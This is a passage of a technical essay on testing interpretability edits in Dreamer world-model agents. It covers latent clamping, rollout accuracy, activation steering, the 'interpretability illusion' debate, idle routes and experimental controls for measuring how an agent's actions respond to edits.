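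Barker and Leonetti (2026), in *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language*, call the rollouts of a DreamerV3 agent plans and train a translator to describe them in words before the agent acts. In deterministic environments, the descriptions matched what the agent went on to do, so the rollouts were good forecasts. This is unsurprising, because the same actor chooses the actions in both the rollout and the environment. But the word "plan" can obscure the fact that the agent would have acted the same way if nobody had generated the rollout.

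A clamped rollout shows what the model predicts if a feature persists. It also shows what the actor would do in each imagined state, because the actor's output for a given (h, z) is the same whether the state came from imagination or from real images. The second finding is less useful if real images could never produce those states.

### Clamping inside a planner

The third premise is false for agents that plan before each action, such as PlaNet and TD-MPC2, because the predicted states help determine which action they choose.

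Suppose a planner predicts a return of 5 for going left and 4 for going right, so it goes left. The experimenter then holds the "obstacle on the left" feature active in every candidate's rollout. The predicted returns become 1 and 4, and the planner goes right. This shows that the original choice depended on the model predicting a clear path on the left. The experimenter has to hold the feature active for all candidates, since doing so for only some would bias the comparison.

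*Understanding the limits of latent world models* describes a planner whose choice of action is easy to trace to its predicted states. The researchers took trained TD-MPC2 models, discarded the reward, value and policy networks, and planned with the latent dynamics alone. At every step, the planner encoded the current observation and rolled the model forward for each candidate action sequence. A small network decoded the physical state at each predicted step, and the planner summed the weighted squared distances from a goal state. For the swing-up tasks, it tried 300 sequences in each of 30 search rounds, then executed only the first action of the best plan. The score includes every predicted state within the horizon, so clamping any of them can change the action.

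The same experiment shows how much a planner depends on accurate predictions. Planning did as well as TD-MPC2's own controller where the latent predictions were accurate, but the reward dropped sharply for Pendulum and CartPole from images, where the predictions were poor.

A search also tends to find action sequences for which the model's predictions are too favorable. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) searched over actions in the latent spaces of several world models, including a Dreamer. Success fell to between 3% and 8% for every model, which the paper attributes to the planner exploiting errors in the dynamics. A clamp puts the model in unfamiliar states and may give the search more errors to exploit, so a changed choice could reflect a model error instead of the feature. Attaching a planner to Dreamer's world model also creates a new agent, whose choices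 are not evidence about Dreamer's actor.

### Training on altered rollouts

An experimenter can also alter the rollouts the actor learns from. This changes the actor's weights, so it can change real behavior even though the trained agent doesn't use rollouts when choosing actions.

*Mind Dreamer* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) changes where rollouts begin. It adds a generator network that takes a stored state and random noise and outputs a new starting state. Training rewards the generator for states that lead to high value or in which the agent is uncertain. It penalizes states from which the next step is hard to predict, and states that change when the model decodes them into an image and encodes the image again. The actor and critic then learn from rollouts that start in the generated states.

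On the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks, Mind Dreamer learned 1.67 times as fast as DreamerV3 on average, and up to 8.8 times as fast when rewards were rare. These results are good evidence that altering imagination can affect what an agent learns. However, Mind Dreamer does not clamp a latent, because it generates only the start of an imagined rollout and then lets the model run without further intervention.

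A similar experiment could use a clamp. The researcher would train two actors in the same world model, holding the obstacle feature at "absent" in every rollout for one of them. If only the other actor learned to swerve around real obstacles, imagined obstacles would be necessary for learning to swerve. That would explain where the habit came from, but the researcher would still need to edit h_t or z_t to find out what triggers it at a particular moment.

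The penalty on states that change when decoded and re-encoded is also useful for clamping. If an experimenter decodes a clamped state, re-encodes the image, and gets a very different state, the clamped value doesn't match any image the model can produce.

### How accurate the rollouts are

A clamped rollout is informative about the real environment only if the model predicts that environment accurately. DreamerV3's predictions can be poor even without clamping. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* compares its imagined states with inferred ones in CartPole. When DreamerV3 received the physical state directly, its predictions explained 95.2% of the variance after 10 steps and 81.9% after 30. Its predictions from images explained 63.8% after 10 steps.

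Berger and colleagues found a type of error that is particularly problematic for clamping. They studied RSSMs with Gaussian and with categorical codes on four simulated control tasks, with five training runs each. The categorical version resembles DreamerV3's world model but leaves out DreamerV3's other changes. To measure uncertainty, they trained five extra networks to predict the next state and recorded how much their predictions disagreed. They then started 50-step rollouts from the most and the least familiar states.

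Rollouts from unfamiliar states became unstable in a conventional model of the robot's physical state, but in the RSSM they drifted toward regions that were well represented in training. The researchers describe this as an observation because it is based on two-dimensional plots of the best run for each task.

In one experiment, researchers decoded a robot's body position at each imagined step and compared it with the position in a simulator that executed the same actions. The position error grew during the rollout. Disagreement started high for unfamiliar states but soon fell to the level for familiar ones, so low disagreement didn't mean that the prediction was right.

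Clamping part of the latent can put the state in an unusual configuration, and the rest of the state could then drift back toward an ordinary scene. For example, if the clamped part represents an obstacle, the unclamped part might describe a scene without it, even though the rollout looks smooth and shows little ensemble disagreement. The decoded images could reveal this mismatch, as could the probability the prior assigns to the clamped value.

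Berger and colleagues also compared predicted rewards with the simulator's rewards for the same actions, using 5,000 rollouts per setting. One-step predictions from states that included the latest image were accurate, but closed-loop rollouts consistently overestimated reward. The familiar regions seem to be where the agent does well, since a trained agent spends most of its time succeeding. Comparing a clamped rollout with an unclamped one removes this bias only if it is equal in both. If the clamp keeps the state out of a high-reward region, the unclamped rollout will overestimate reward more, and the obstacle will appear to reduce reward more than it does.

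### Imagined effects of actions

The closed-loop design also relies on the model to correctly predict the effect of the actor's response, such as braking for the held obstacle. Vakalis's audit tested this kind of prediction in other world models. It first checks that a readout can find the task variable in real encoded states and detect the real effect of a change in action. It compares the imagined effect with the real one only after both checks pass.

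On Cheetah, a running task, the variable was the torso's speed five steps later. Vakalis tested each model on 96 groups of cases, each with three starting points and six contrasts between actions. The table gives R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction. The column for real effects shows the readout's R² when it receives the real outcome, which is a fairer standard than 1.

| Task and model | Runs | R², real effects | R², imagined effects |
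| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheetah, LeWorldModel | 3 | 0.127 to 0.198 | -6.33 to -3.36 |
| Cheetah, PreJEPA | 5 | about 0.390 | -0.005 to 0.064 |
| Finger Spin, LeWorldModel | 3 | 0.733 to 0.789 | -0.869, 0.287 and 0.367 |

For LeWorldModel on Cheetah, the imagined effects were less accurate than predicting no effect. PreJEPA, which predicts the features of a frozen image encoder, was about as accurate as predicting no effect. In all 11 runs, the imagined outcome was less accurate than the readout applied to the real outcome.

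The LeWorldModel failure would be hard to notice because the overall predicted change in its features was in nearly the right direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89. But the part that mattered for torso speed was nearly unrelated to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. A clamped rollout could likewise contain a plausible sequence of states but give the wrong prediction about whether braking helps.

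Neither model is an RSSM, and the results varied between tasks and even between training runs. Vakalis did not test imagined action effects in Dreamer and calls them "uncertified". Anyone interpreting a closed-loop clamp should therefore first run this kind of audit on their own agent.

Vakalis also found that, across five PreJEPA models, disagreement tracked prediction error fairly well for actions like the trained policy's (rank correlation 0.678) but hardly at all for random actions (0.027). A clamped rollout may be closer to the random-action case, where disagreement is a poor warning sign.

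### Steering toward a target value

The closest experiments that repeat an edit and measure behavior come from robotics. Earlier researchers steered a robot by holding selected neurons constant in a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that this can shift behavior but often makes the robot fail its task, because the constant doesn't adapt as the situation changes. The paper instead proposes measuring the concept itself at each step, such as the height of the robot's movement, and adjusting the neurons according to how far it is from the target.

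In Dreamer, the meaning of a categorical variable can depend on the recurrent state h, so holding the variable at class 5 may not keep an obstacle in place once h has changed. An experimenter could instead read the obstacle's position from the imagined state at each step and correct the state to return the obstacle to its original position.

Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, developed such a correction for models that predict future video and robot actions together. They obtained a direction by comparing activations under normal and disturbed conditions. In simplified form, with u as the direction and c as the target, their method is

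```
error        e = c - uᵀ s
correction   s ← s + K e u
```

Setting K to the number 1 gives the projection clamp, and setting it to 0 gives no edit. Hong and colleagues compute K as a matrix from a linear approximation of the network, balancing the remaining error against the size of the corrections. Their steps are the network's successive layers during a single prediction, so the method doesn't hold a feature through imagined time as a Dreamer clamp would.

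They tested it on simulated object-handling tasks with a tilted camera, a displaced gripper or noisy images. The table gives success rates for the Cosmos-Policy model, averaged over five tasks with 30 trials each.

| Disturbance | No steering | Fixed vector added | Feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera angle | 46.0% | 49.3% | 59.3% |
| Gripper position | 61.3% | 63.3% | 72.7% |
| Image noise | 26.7% | 67.3% | 58.7% |

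Each figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so the differences of 9 to 10 points between the two kinds of steering are only suggestive. The gain from either kind of steering under image noise is much clearer.

In a second model, LingBot-VA, normal and disturbed activations were hard to separate along any direction. Under image noise, adding a fixed vector lowered the success rate from 59% to 38%, while feedback left it at 56%. Hong and colleagues attribute the drop to oversteering. A fixed vector is added at full strength even when the feature is already at its target, whereas the feedback correction shrinks to zero.

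## What a change in the actor's choice shows

Suppose a Dreamer agent is driving along a road and brakes with probability 0.10. An experimenter edits its state to include an obstacle, and the probability rises to 0.60. If the two runs share everything else, the edit caused the change. To conclude that obstacles make this agent brake, the experimenter also has to show four things:

1. The edit changed the intended feature.
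2. It changed little else that affects the actor.
3. The actor responds to the edited state as it responds to ordinary ones.
4. The edit worked through a route that also operates when nobody edits the agent.

If adding an obstacle makes the agent brake, this shows only that an obstacle is enough to make it brake in that situation. To explain why the agent braked in a particular case, the experimenter has to start from the state in which it braked, remove the obstacle, and see whether the agent drives on.

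### Did the edit change the intended feature?

The experimenter names each edit, and the name can be wrong. A direction labeled "obstacle" may represent dark pixels in the lower half of the image, or no particular feature. On Cartpole, for instance, one trained editor in *RolloutFaith* improved DreamerV3's pictures as much when the researchers requested no change as when they requested one.

The experimenter can check whether an edit worked by applying a second readout, fitted to other recordings, to the actor's inputs, h and the sampled z. The readout that produced the edit cannot confirm this. The experimenter can also decode the edited state and run the world model forward from it. If the edited state contains an obstacle, the model should predict a collision when the agent keeps driving. The decoder, the reward head and the actor are separate networks, so agreement among several of these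 checks is stronger evidence than any single check.

Another good test is to try the mirror-image edit. An obstacle on the left should make the agent more likely to go right, and vice versa. An edit that merely disturbs the agent is unlikely to produce both effects.

### Did it change anything else?

An edit meant to change one feature may change others too. In ordinary driving, an obstacle ahead comes with a lower speed and a different view of the road, and the network may encode them together. An experimenter can still attribute a change in the actor's choice to the intended feature if the changes in the other features have little effect on the actor, which the experimenter can measure.

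The rise in the probability of braking from 0.10 to 0.60 is a shift of 2.6 in log-odds. Suppose a readout shows that the edit also slightly lowered the encoded speed. The experimenter can lower the encoded speed by the same amount without adding an obstacle. If this shifts the log-odds by 0.4, speed accounts for roughly 15% of the effect. The estimate is rough because effects may not add up in a nonlinear actor. The method also covers only the features the experimenter thought to test.

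The T-maze experiment by Déletang and colleagues shows why it is worth testing a rival feature directly. Besides moving the reward pill, they set the floor to sand or grass regardless of where the pill was. Agent A went to the side associated with the floor at least 98.7% of the time. Agent B did so about half the time (51.5% and 49.7%), as expected if the floor didn't affect its choice.

### Is the edited state ordinary enough?

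Edits often produce states that the network would not reach on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found this with three common editing methods in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, and they explain it geometrically. If ordinary states fill a disc of radius r, taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc at 1.41r from its center. Copying h from one Dreamer run and z from another can also produce a state outside the ordinary range, in more dimensions.

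An unusual state after an edit is a reason to check further, not to discard the result, because the difference is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. Useful checks include the probability that the encoder assigns to the edited code, whether h is within its possible range, and a comparison with a re-encoded image.

### Routes that are normally idle

An edit can also produce the expected action through a part of the network that ordinary inputs never activate. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, raised this objection to edits that copy a state along a single direction:

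```
s' = s + ((s_D - s) · v) v        s_D = donor state, v has length 1
```

One example is a small network that takes a number x and outputs it unchanged. Its hidden state is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second entry plus the third. The first entry varies with x but doesn't affect the output. Changing the second entry would change the output, but the network always sets it to 0.

Let x be 1 in the run under study and 5 in the donor run. Copying the third entry changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, as it should. Copying along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 instead gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This second edit produces the right output by changing the second entry, which is always 0 in normal use.

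Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in the language model GPT-2 Small, on a task where it completes a sentence with one of two names. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that copying along it produces a desired output. In one layer, copying along the trained direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name. Copying the layer's whole activation instead strengthened the preference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the layer's output, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%.

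#### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that networks naturally spread features over directions that later layers partly ignore, so even a correct direction can fail the removal test. When they apply the test to the third entry of the small network, which both sides agree carries x, only 20% of the effect remains.

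The same arithmetic leaves the misleading direction with 40% of its effect, so the test favors the wrong one. This happens only if the shortened direction is not rescaled to length 1. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to increase the discrepancy, but in this network it eliminates the discrepancy. Both directions keep their full effect, so the test gives the same result for both. The small network therefore shows that idle routes are possible, but not that the removal test can find them.

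Wu and colleagues also interpret the GPT-2 result as a failure to find anything, because the trained direction made the model choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases. They would find well-supported examples of such routes interesting as facts about the network's structure, which is reasonable if the aim is to describe everything a network could compute. But an entry that is always 0 in ordinary play can't explain an agent's ordinary choices.

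#### Comparing a part with the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose comparing the effect of every partial edit with the effect of copying the whole state, which involves no training. They prove that if one splits a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of copying each part add up, to first order, to the effect of copying the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the state has an opposite effect.

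In one set of language-model experiments, distributed alignment search (DAS) often had a larger effect than copying the whole state, mainly because its usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects. Training DAS to match a target effect instead removed most of the excess.

In Dreamer, this comparison is made by copying both h and z from a donor run. Suppose the copy raises the log-odds of braking by 2.6, and a direction trained on the same donor raises them by 4. The extra 1.4 reflects how the experimenter chose the direction and is not additional evidence about obstacles. However, an edit can pass this comparison and still use an idle route, as in the small network, where the misleading direction and the whole-state copy both raise the output by 4.

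#### Planted routes

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026, not the Liu and Chen who edited velocities) added idle routes to four language models to learn which edits use them. The routes stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Switching the routes off after an edit showed whether its success had depended on them. The researchers ran about 1.4 million edits.

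An edited state's distance from natural states was a poor guide to whether the edit worked through a planted route. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", successful edits that used a planted route were farther from their nearest natural state than other successful edits in only 21% to 46% of comparisons. An edited state can therefore be close to natural ones and still activate an unusual route.

Their alternative limits each later neuron to the range seen in natural runs with the same output, then measures how much of the model's preference for that output disappears. This ranked the edits correctly in 82% to 100% of comparisons when the planted route pushed individual neurons out of their normal ranges. When only the combination of neuron values was unusual, it ranked them correctly in 39% to 70% of comparisons on the three larger models (chance is 50%).

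An experimenter could adapt this test to Dreamer by recording the range of each hidden unit's activation in the actor over ordinary states in which the agent brakes. They would then run the actor on the edited state with each unit limited to its recorded range. If the probability of braking fell from 0.60 to nearly 0.10, the edit must have relied on activity that doesn't occur when the agent brakes in ordinary states.

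In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on neurons outside their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one test that kept DAS away from the directions that normally carry the feature. When DAS trained on the pronoun task with visible planted routes present, those routes accounted for most of the effect in 81% to 100% of its successes. Idle routes are therefore a greater concern for an edit optimized to change the action than for a state copied from a donor. No one seems to have estimated how common idle routes are in Dreamer actors.

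### Measuring the actor's response

Let p be the actor's distribution over actions without the edit and p' the distribution with it. Three useful measures are

```
shift in log-odds     log [p'(a) / p'(b)] - log [p(a) / p(b)]
KL divergence         Σ_a p(a) log [p(a) / p'(a)]
shift in value        v(h', z') - v(h, z)
```

where v is the critic's estimate. For an actor with continuous actions, the experimenter can compare the mean and spread of each action instead of log-odds.

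The most obvious measure, whether the most likely action changed, can be misleading. The table shows three invented edits to an agent that can go left, go right or brake.

| Probabilities before (left, right, brake) | Probabilities after | Top action changes? | Shift in log-odds, right against left | KL, in nats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.48, 0.46, 0.06 | 0.46, 0.48, 0.06 | yes | 0.09 | 0.001 |
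| 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.55, 0.44, 0.01 | no | 3.66 | 0.49 |
| 0.48, 0.42, 0.10 | 0.16, 0.14, 0.70 | yes | 0 | 0.79 |

In the top row, the preferred action changes although the edit does almost nothing. In the middle row, the preferred action stays the same, but an agent that samples its actions will now go right 22 times as often. In the bottom row, the edit makes the agent brake without changing its preference between left and right, so the log-odds between those two actions would miss the effect.

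KL divergence measures the change across all the actions, but it doesn't show which actions became more likely. It is also never negative, so its average over many trials is above zero for any edit that affects the actor at all. That average needs to be compared with the average for random edits of the same size.

The GPT-2 dispute was partly about this choice of measure. Makelov and colleagues consider a 46.7% reduction in preference important even though it rarely changes the answer, because three components with that effect would together change it. Wu and colleagues point out that a percentage can make a tiny effect look large. If an edit lowers the probability of a name from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes about half of the preference but leaves the model's behavior essentially the same. Reporting the log-odds shift and both probabilities avoids this problem.

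The 1% uniform mixture in DreamerV3's actor also limits the log-odds. With three actions, no probability can fall below 0.0033, so the log-odds between two actions can't exceed about 5.7. If the log-odds are already near that limit, an intervention can't raise them much further, so the experimenter should also compare the actor's logits from before the mixing.

#### The critic's value

A change in the critic's value helps to interpret the actor's response, although it can't explain why the agent braked. If an added obstacle lowers the value but leaves the action unchanged, the agent may encode the obstacle but have no better option. If the action changes but the value doesn't, the agent may have two equally good ways to proceed.

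#### Behavior over an episode

To compare two live episodes fairly, the experimenter has to start them from the same simulator state and use the same random draws. *Do-JEPA* (2026) describes a strict version of this procedure for testing the effects of actions. The strict version saves the full simulator state, including object contacts and the random-number generator's state, and a replayed branch matches the original exactly.

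An edit that strongly changes the action probabilities at one step may hardly change the outcome. Suppose a one-shot edit raises the probability of braking to 0.60, but new images lower it to 0.30 at the next step and 0.12 at the one after. If the car needs three consecutive braking steps to stop, it will stop within those steps only about 2% of the time. The experimenter should therefore report how long the action probabilities stay changed as well as how the episode ends.

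Recording only whether the agent succeeds can also hide an effect. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed a useless key in a grid world. Their agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17%, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward the key.

### When nothing changes

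If an edit doesn't change the actor's output, the actor may not use the feature, or it may get the same information elsewhere. The table gives the probability of braking for two invented actors that can read information about an obstacle from h, z, or both.

| Obstacle encoded in | Either place is enough | Both places are needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| h and z | 98% | 98% |
| h only | 98% | 2% |
| z only | 98% | 2% |
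| neither | 2% | 2% |

If an actor brakes when either h or z encodes an obstacle, removing the obstacle from z changes nothing as long as h still encodes it, but adding one to z on an empty road makes the agent brake. If the actor brakes only when both encode the obstacle, removing it from z stops the braking, and adding one to z alone changes nothing. Testing both additions and removals, and editing h and z together as well as separately, distinguishes these actors from one that ignores obstacles.

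Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 spreads information about a name's position across several attention heads, the parallel units that make up part of a layer. Editing any single head produced the desired answer in 0% of cases, so testing the heads one by one would have suggested that none of them carried the information. Editing the two most important heads together succeeded less than 20% of the time, and the success rate kept rising as they edited more heads.

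A network can also compensate for an edit. Makelov and colleagues mention backup components that are normally inactive but take over when someone changes the usual component. In that case, the usual component matters in ordinary play even though disabling it has no visible effect.

### Controls

Each control addresses a different alternative explanation.

| Control | What the experimenter does | What it rules out |
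| --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | runs the same hooks but writes back the original values | errors in the code, mismatched noise, and a change that would have happened anyway |
| Norm-matched random edit | changes the state by the same amount in a random direction | an effect of the edit's size alone |
| Wrong object | makes the same change to something else, such as a parked car instead of the obstacle ahead | a response to any change of this kind |
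| Wrong time | copies the state from an earlier or later step of the donor run | a response to general features of that run |
| Restore one component | returns h or z to its unedited value after the edit | the possibility that the later effect depends on the restored part |

With shared noise, the no-edit run should match the original exactly. It also provides a baseline for judging whether an edit succeeded. In the two-disc model, the unedited predictions also passed the test that had made the position edit seem accurate.

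The Sokoban experiments showed that comparing the real edit with one random edit is not enough. With 99 random edits, the real edit would have the largest effect by chance 1 time in 100.

A control edit in Dreamer should be the same size as the real edit. Switching the class of one categorical variable in z changes the one-hot code by a length of √2, whichever class it switches to, so the control should switch the same number of variables. A random direction in h is likely to create an unusual state, which makes it a different kind of disturbance from the real edit. The difference between two ordinary values of h, scaled to the real edit's length, is a closer match, although the result may still be unusual.

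The out-of-date reference logits in *RolloutFaith* served as a wrong-time control for predicted pictures. The equivalent test on an actor would copy the state from a moment in the donor run before the obstacle appeared. If the agent still braked, it would be responding to something in the donor run other than the obstacle.

### What researchers have measured in Dreamer

Only a few studies have measured how a Dreamer agent's behavior responds to edits, and they edited images. The *ARB4WM* tests and *VIGOR* mainly measured the agent's score. The *ARB4WM* saliency maps also recorded shifts in the actor's mean action, but only for a single frame.

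No one appears to have published an experiment that edits a Dreamer agent's h or z and measures what its actor then does, though a paper on another topic could contain one. *RolloutFaith* makes the most similar edits, but it scores only predicted images. *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) maps the critic's values over 20,000 latent codes from a DreamerV2 agent and decodes 50-step imagined rollouts, but it describes no edits to the codes.

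### When two edits disagree

If two edits are meant to change the same feature and only one changes the action, the difference helps locate the cause. In the three invented cases below, the agent normally brakes with probability 0.10.

#### The image edit works and the z edit doesn't

Painting an obstacle into the current frame raises the probability of braking to 0.60. Setting three categorical variables to classes that usually accompany an obstacle raises it only to 0.12.

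Within a single step, the image can affect the actor only through z, so the painted frame must have changed z in a way that the direct edit did not. The agent may encode obstacles in more than those three variables, or it may be braking because the paint left an edge or changed the brightness.

The next test is to copy the whole code from the painted frame into the original run. If this doesn't give 0.60 again, there is a mistake in the code or the noise. The experimenter can then copy the changed variables in small groups to find the ones that matter. Finally, they can paint a patch of plain road over the same area. If that changes the same variables and makes the agent brake, the retouching is responsible. If it doesn't, the direct edit was probably incomplete.

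#### The h edit works and the image edit doesn't

When the experimenter copies h from a run in which a slow car has been ahead for some time, the probability of braking rises to 0.70. Painting the same car into the current frame raises it only to 0.11.

The agent may need to see the car for several frames before it brakes. The encoder may have failed to register the painted car. Or the donor's h may contain something else that causes braking, such as a lower speed.

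The experimenter could test whether evidence builds up by painting the car into the last 20 frames and replaying the recorded actions. If the probability rises with the number of painted frames, that explanation is likely. If it stays near 0.11, the experimenter can decode the new state to see whether the car is there. If the decoded picture shows the car, the experimenter can then copy h from runs at the donor's speed but with an empty road. If the agent brakes after those copies too, speed is a better explanation than the car.

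#### The clamp works and the one-shot edit doesn't

In a live agent, holding two variables of z at their "obstacle" classes for ten steps raises the probability of braking at the tenth step to 0.65. Setting them only at the first step leaves that probability at 0.10.

The actor may respond mainly to the current code, which still contains the obstacle at the tenth step only under the clamp. The obstacle may also need repeated input to build up in h. A less interesting possibility is that the clamp prevents those two variables from recording anything else, and the agent brakes because its information about the road is out of date. Three further runs give different results under these explanations:

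| Next test | If the current code matters | If memory builds up | If the clamp blocks information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set the variables only at step 10 | brakes | drives on | drives on |
| Clamp them for steps 1 to 9, then release them | drives on | brakes | brakes |
| Clamp them at their "no obstacle" classes for all ten steps | drives on | drives on | brakes |

The current code and the memory can both contribute to the actor's choice. They do if setting the variables only at step 10 gives a probability of 0.30, releasing the clamp after step 9 gives 0.35, and clamping the variables at "no obstacle" leaves the probability at 0.10.
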